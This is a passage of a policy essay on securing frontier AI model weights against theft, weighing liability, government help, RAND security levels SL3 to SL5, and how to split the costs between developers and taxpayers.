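A security rule is harder to write than to justify. RAND says its security levels are not a compliance regime, and a company could meet every item on the list and still have a gap that a good attacker would find. Regular test attacks by outsiders with access to the company's systems would be a better basis for a rule than a checklist. They would also settle disputes like the one between Anthropic and its assessors. A national rule still wouldn't bind foreign developers, so strict requirements that greatly slowed research could help the rivals they were meant to keep out.

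Making developers pay for the harm after a model is stolen would probably work badly, although it would be simpler because each developer could choose its own security measures. If a state uses the model in secret, nobody will have the evidence to sue, and a company can't pay for losses greater than everything it owns.

### Government help

Rosen wants the US government to give more help to AI developers, who would benefit from classified assessments of the threats against them and from specialists who have defended secret networks. The government already has both, and developers can't buy them. Sharing them would cost taxpayers little, though intelligence agencies may worry about exposing their sources to companies with weak security.

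Whether taxpayers should also pay for equipment and research is a harder question. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. In the worked example, the extra $967 million would reduce the expected loss to people other than the developer by about $2.75 billion, so the public would benefit even if it paid the full amount. But a developer that expects a grant may cut its own spending. A government could avoid this by paying only for measures above a required minimum, or only for the $661 million that the developer wouldn't recover.

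Fairness, however, is a reason for developers to pay. A developer that creates a dangerous asset for profit is in much the same position as a chemical company, which normally pays for its own fences. Subsidies would also make frontier models cheaper to build, which is a poor response to the risk these models create.

### Aiming lower

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers it implausible that companies could reliably keep out a superpower, and argues that security should focus on terrorists and insiders. It would leave the danger from rival superpowers largely to deterrence, since each side could sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects.

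Recent news gives their pessimism some support. According to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. If such networks aren't safe, a company that sells a model over the internet is unlikely to do better. Aiming for SL3 in RAND's scheme, the level meant to stop terrorists and most insiders, would also take far less research time than aiming for SL5, because the leading companies have nearly reached SL3.

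But some threats fall between terrorists and a superpower's best operation. Many states have hackers who are better than criminals but well short of the best, and even a superpower uses ordinary operations for most of its espionage. SL4 would stop most of these operations. It would also force a superpower to choose between using one of its few top teams to steal a model and using that team against a foreign ministry or a weapons laboratory. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues more convincingly against rushing to SL5 than for stopping at SL3.

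### Dividing the bill

Companies should probably pay for SL3, without delay and subject to outside tests, because its measures fit within a normal business and protect the company's own property. Companies could also pay for much of SL4, starting with their most capable unreleased models, while the government contributes intelligence and vetting.

Public money would do the most good in funding the research that SL5 requires. Any number of developers can use the same design for a hardware module that keeps weights safe. If five companies each spent $1 billion inventing one, they would pay $5 billion for much the same result, and each would have reason to keep its design from the others. A government could fund the work once and let all of them use the design. But the design would have to come from people who know how frontier models run, and most of them work for the companies.
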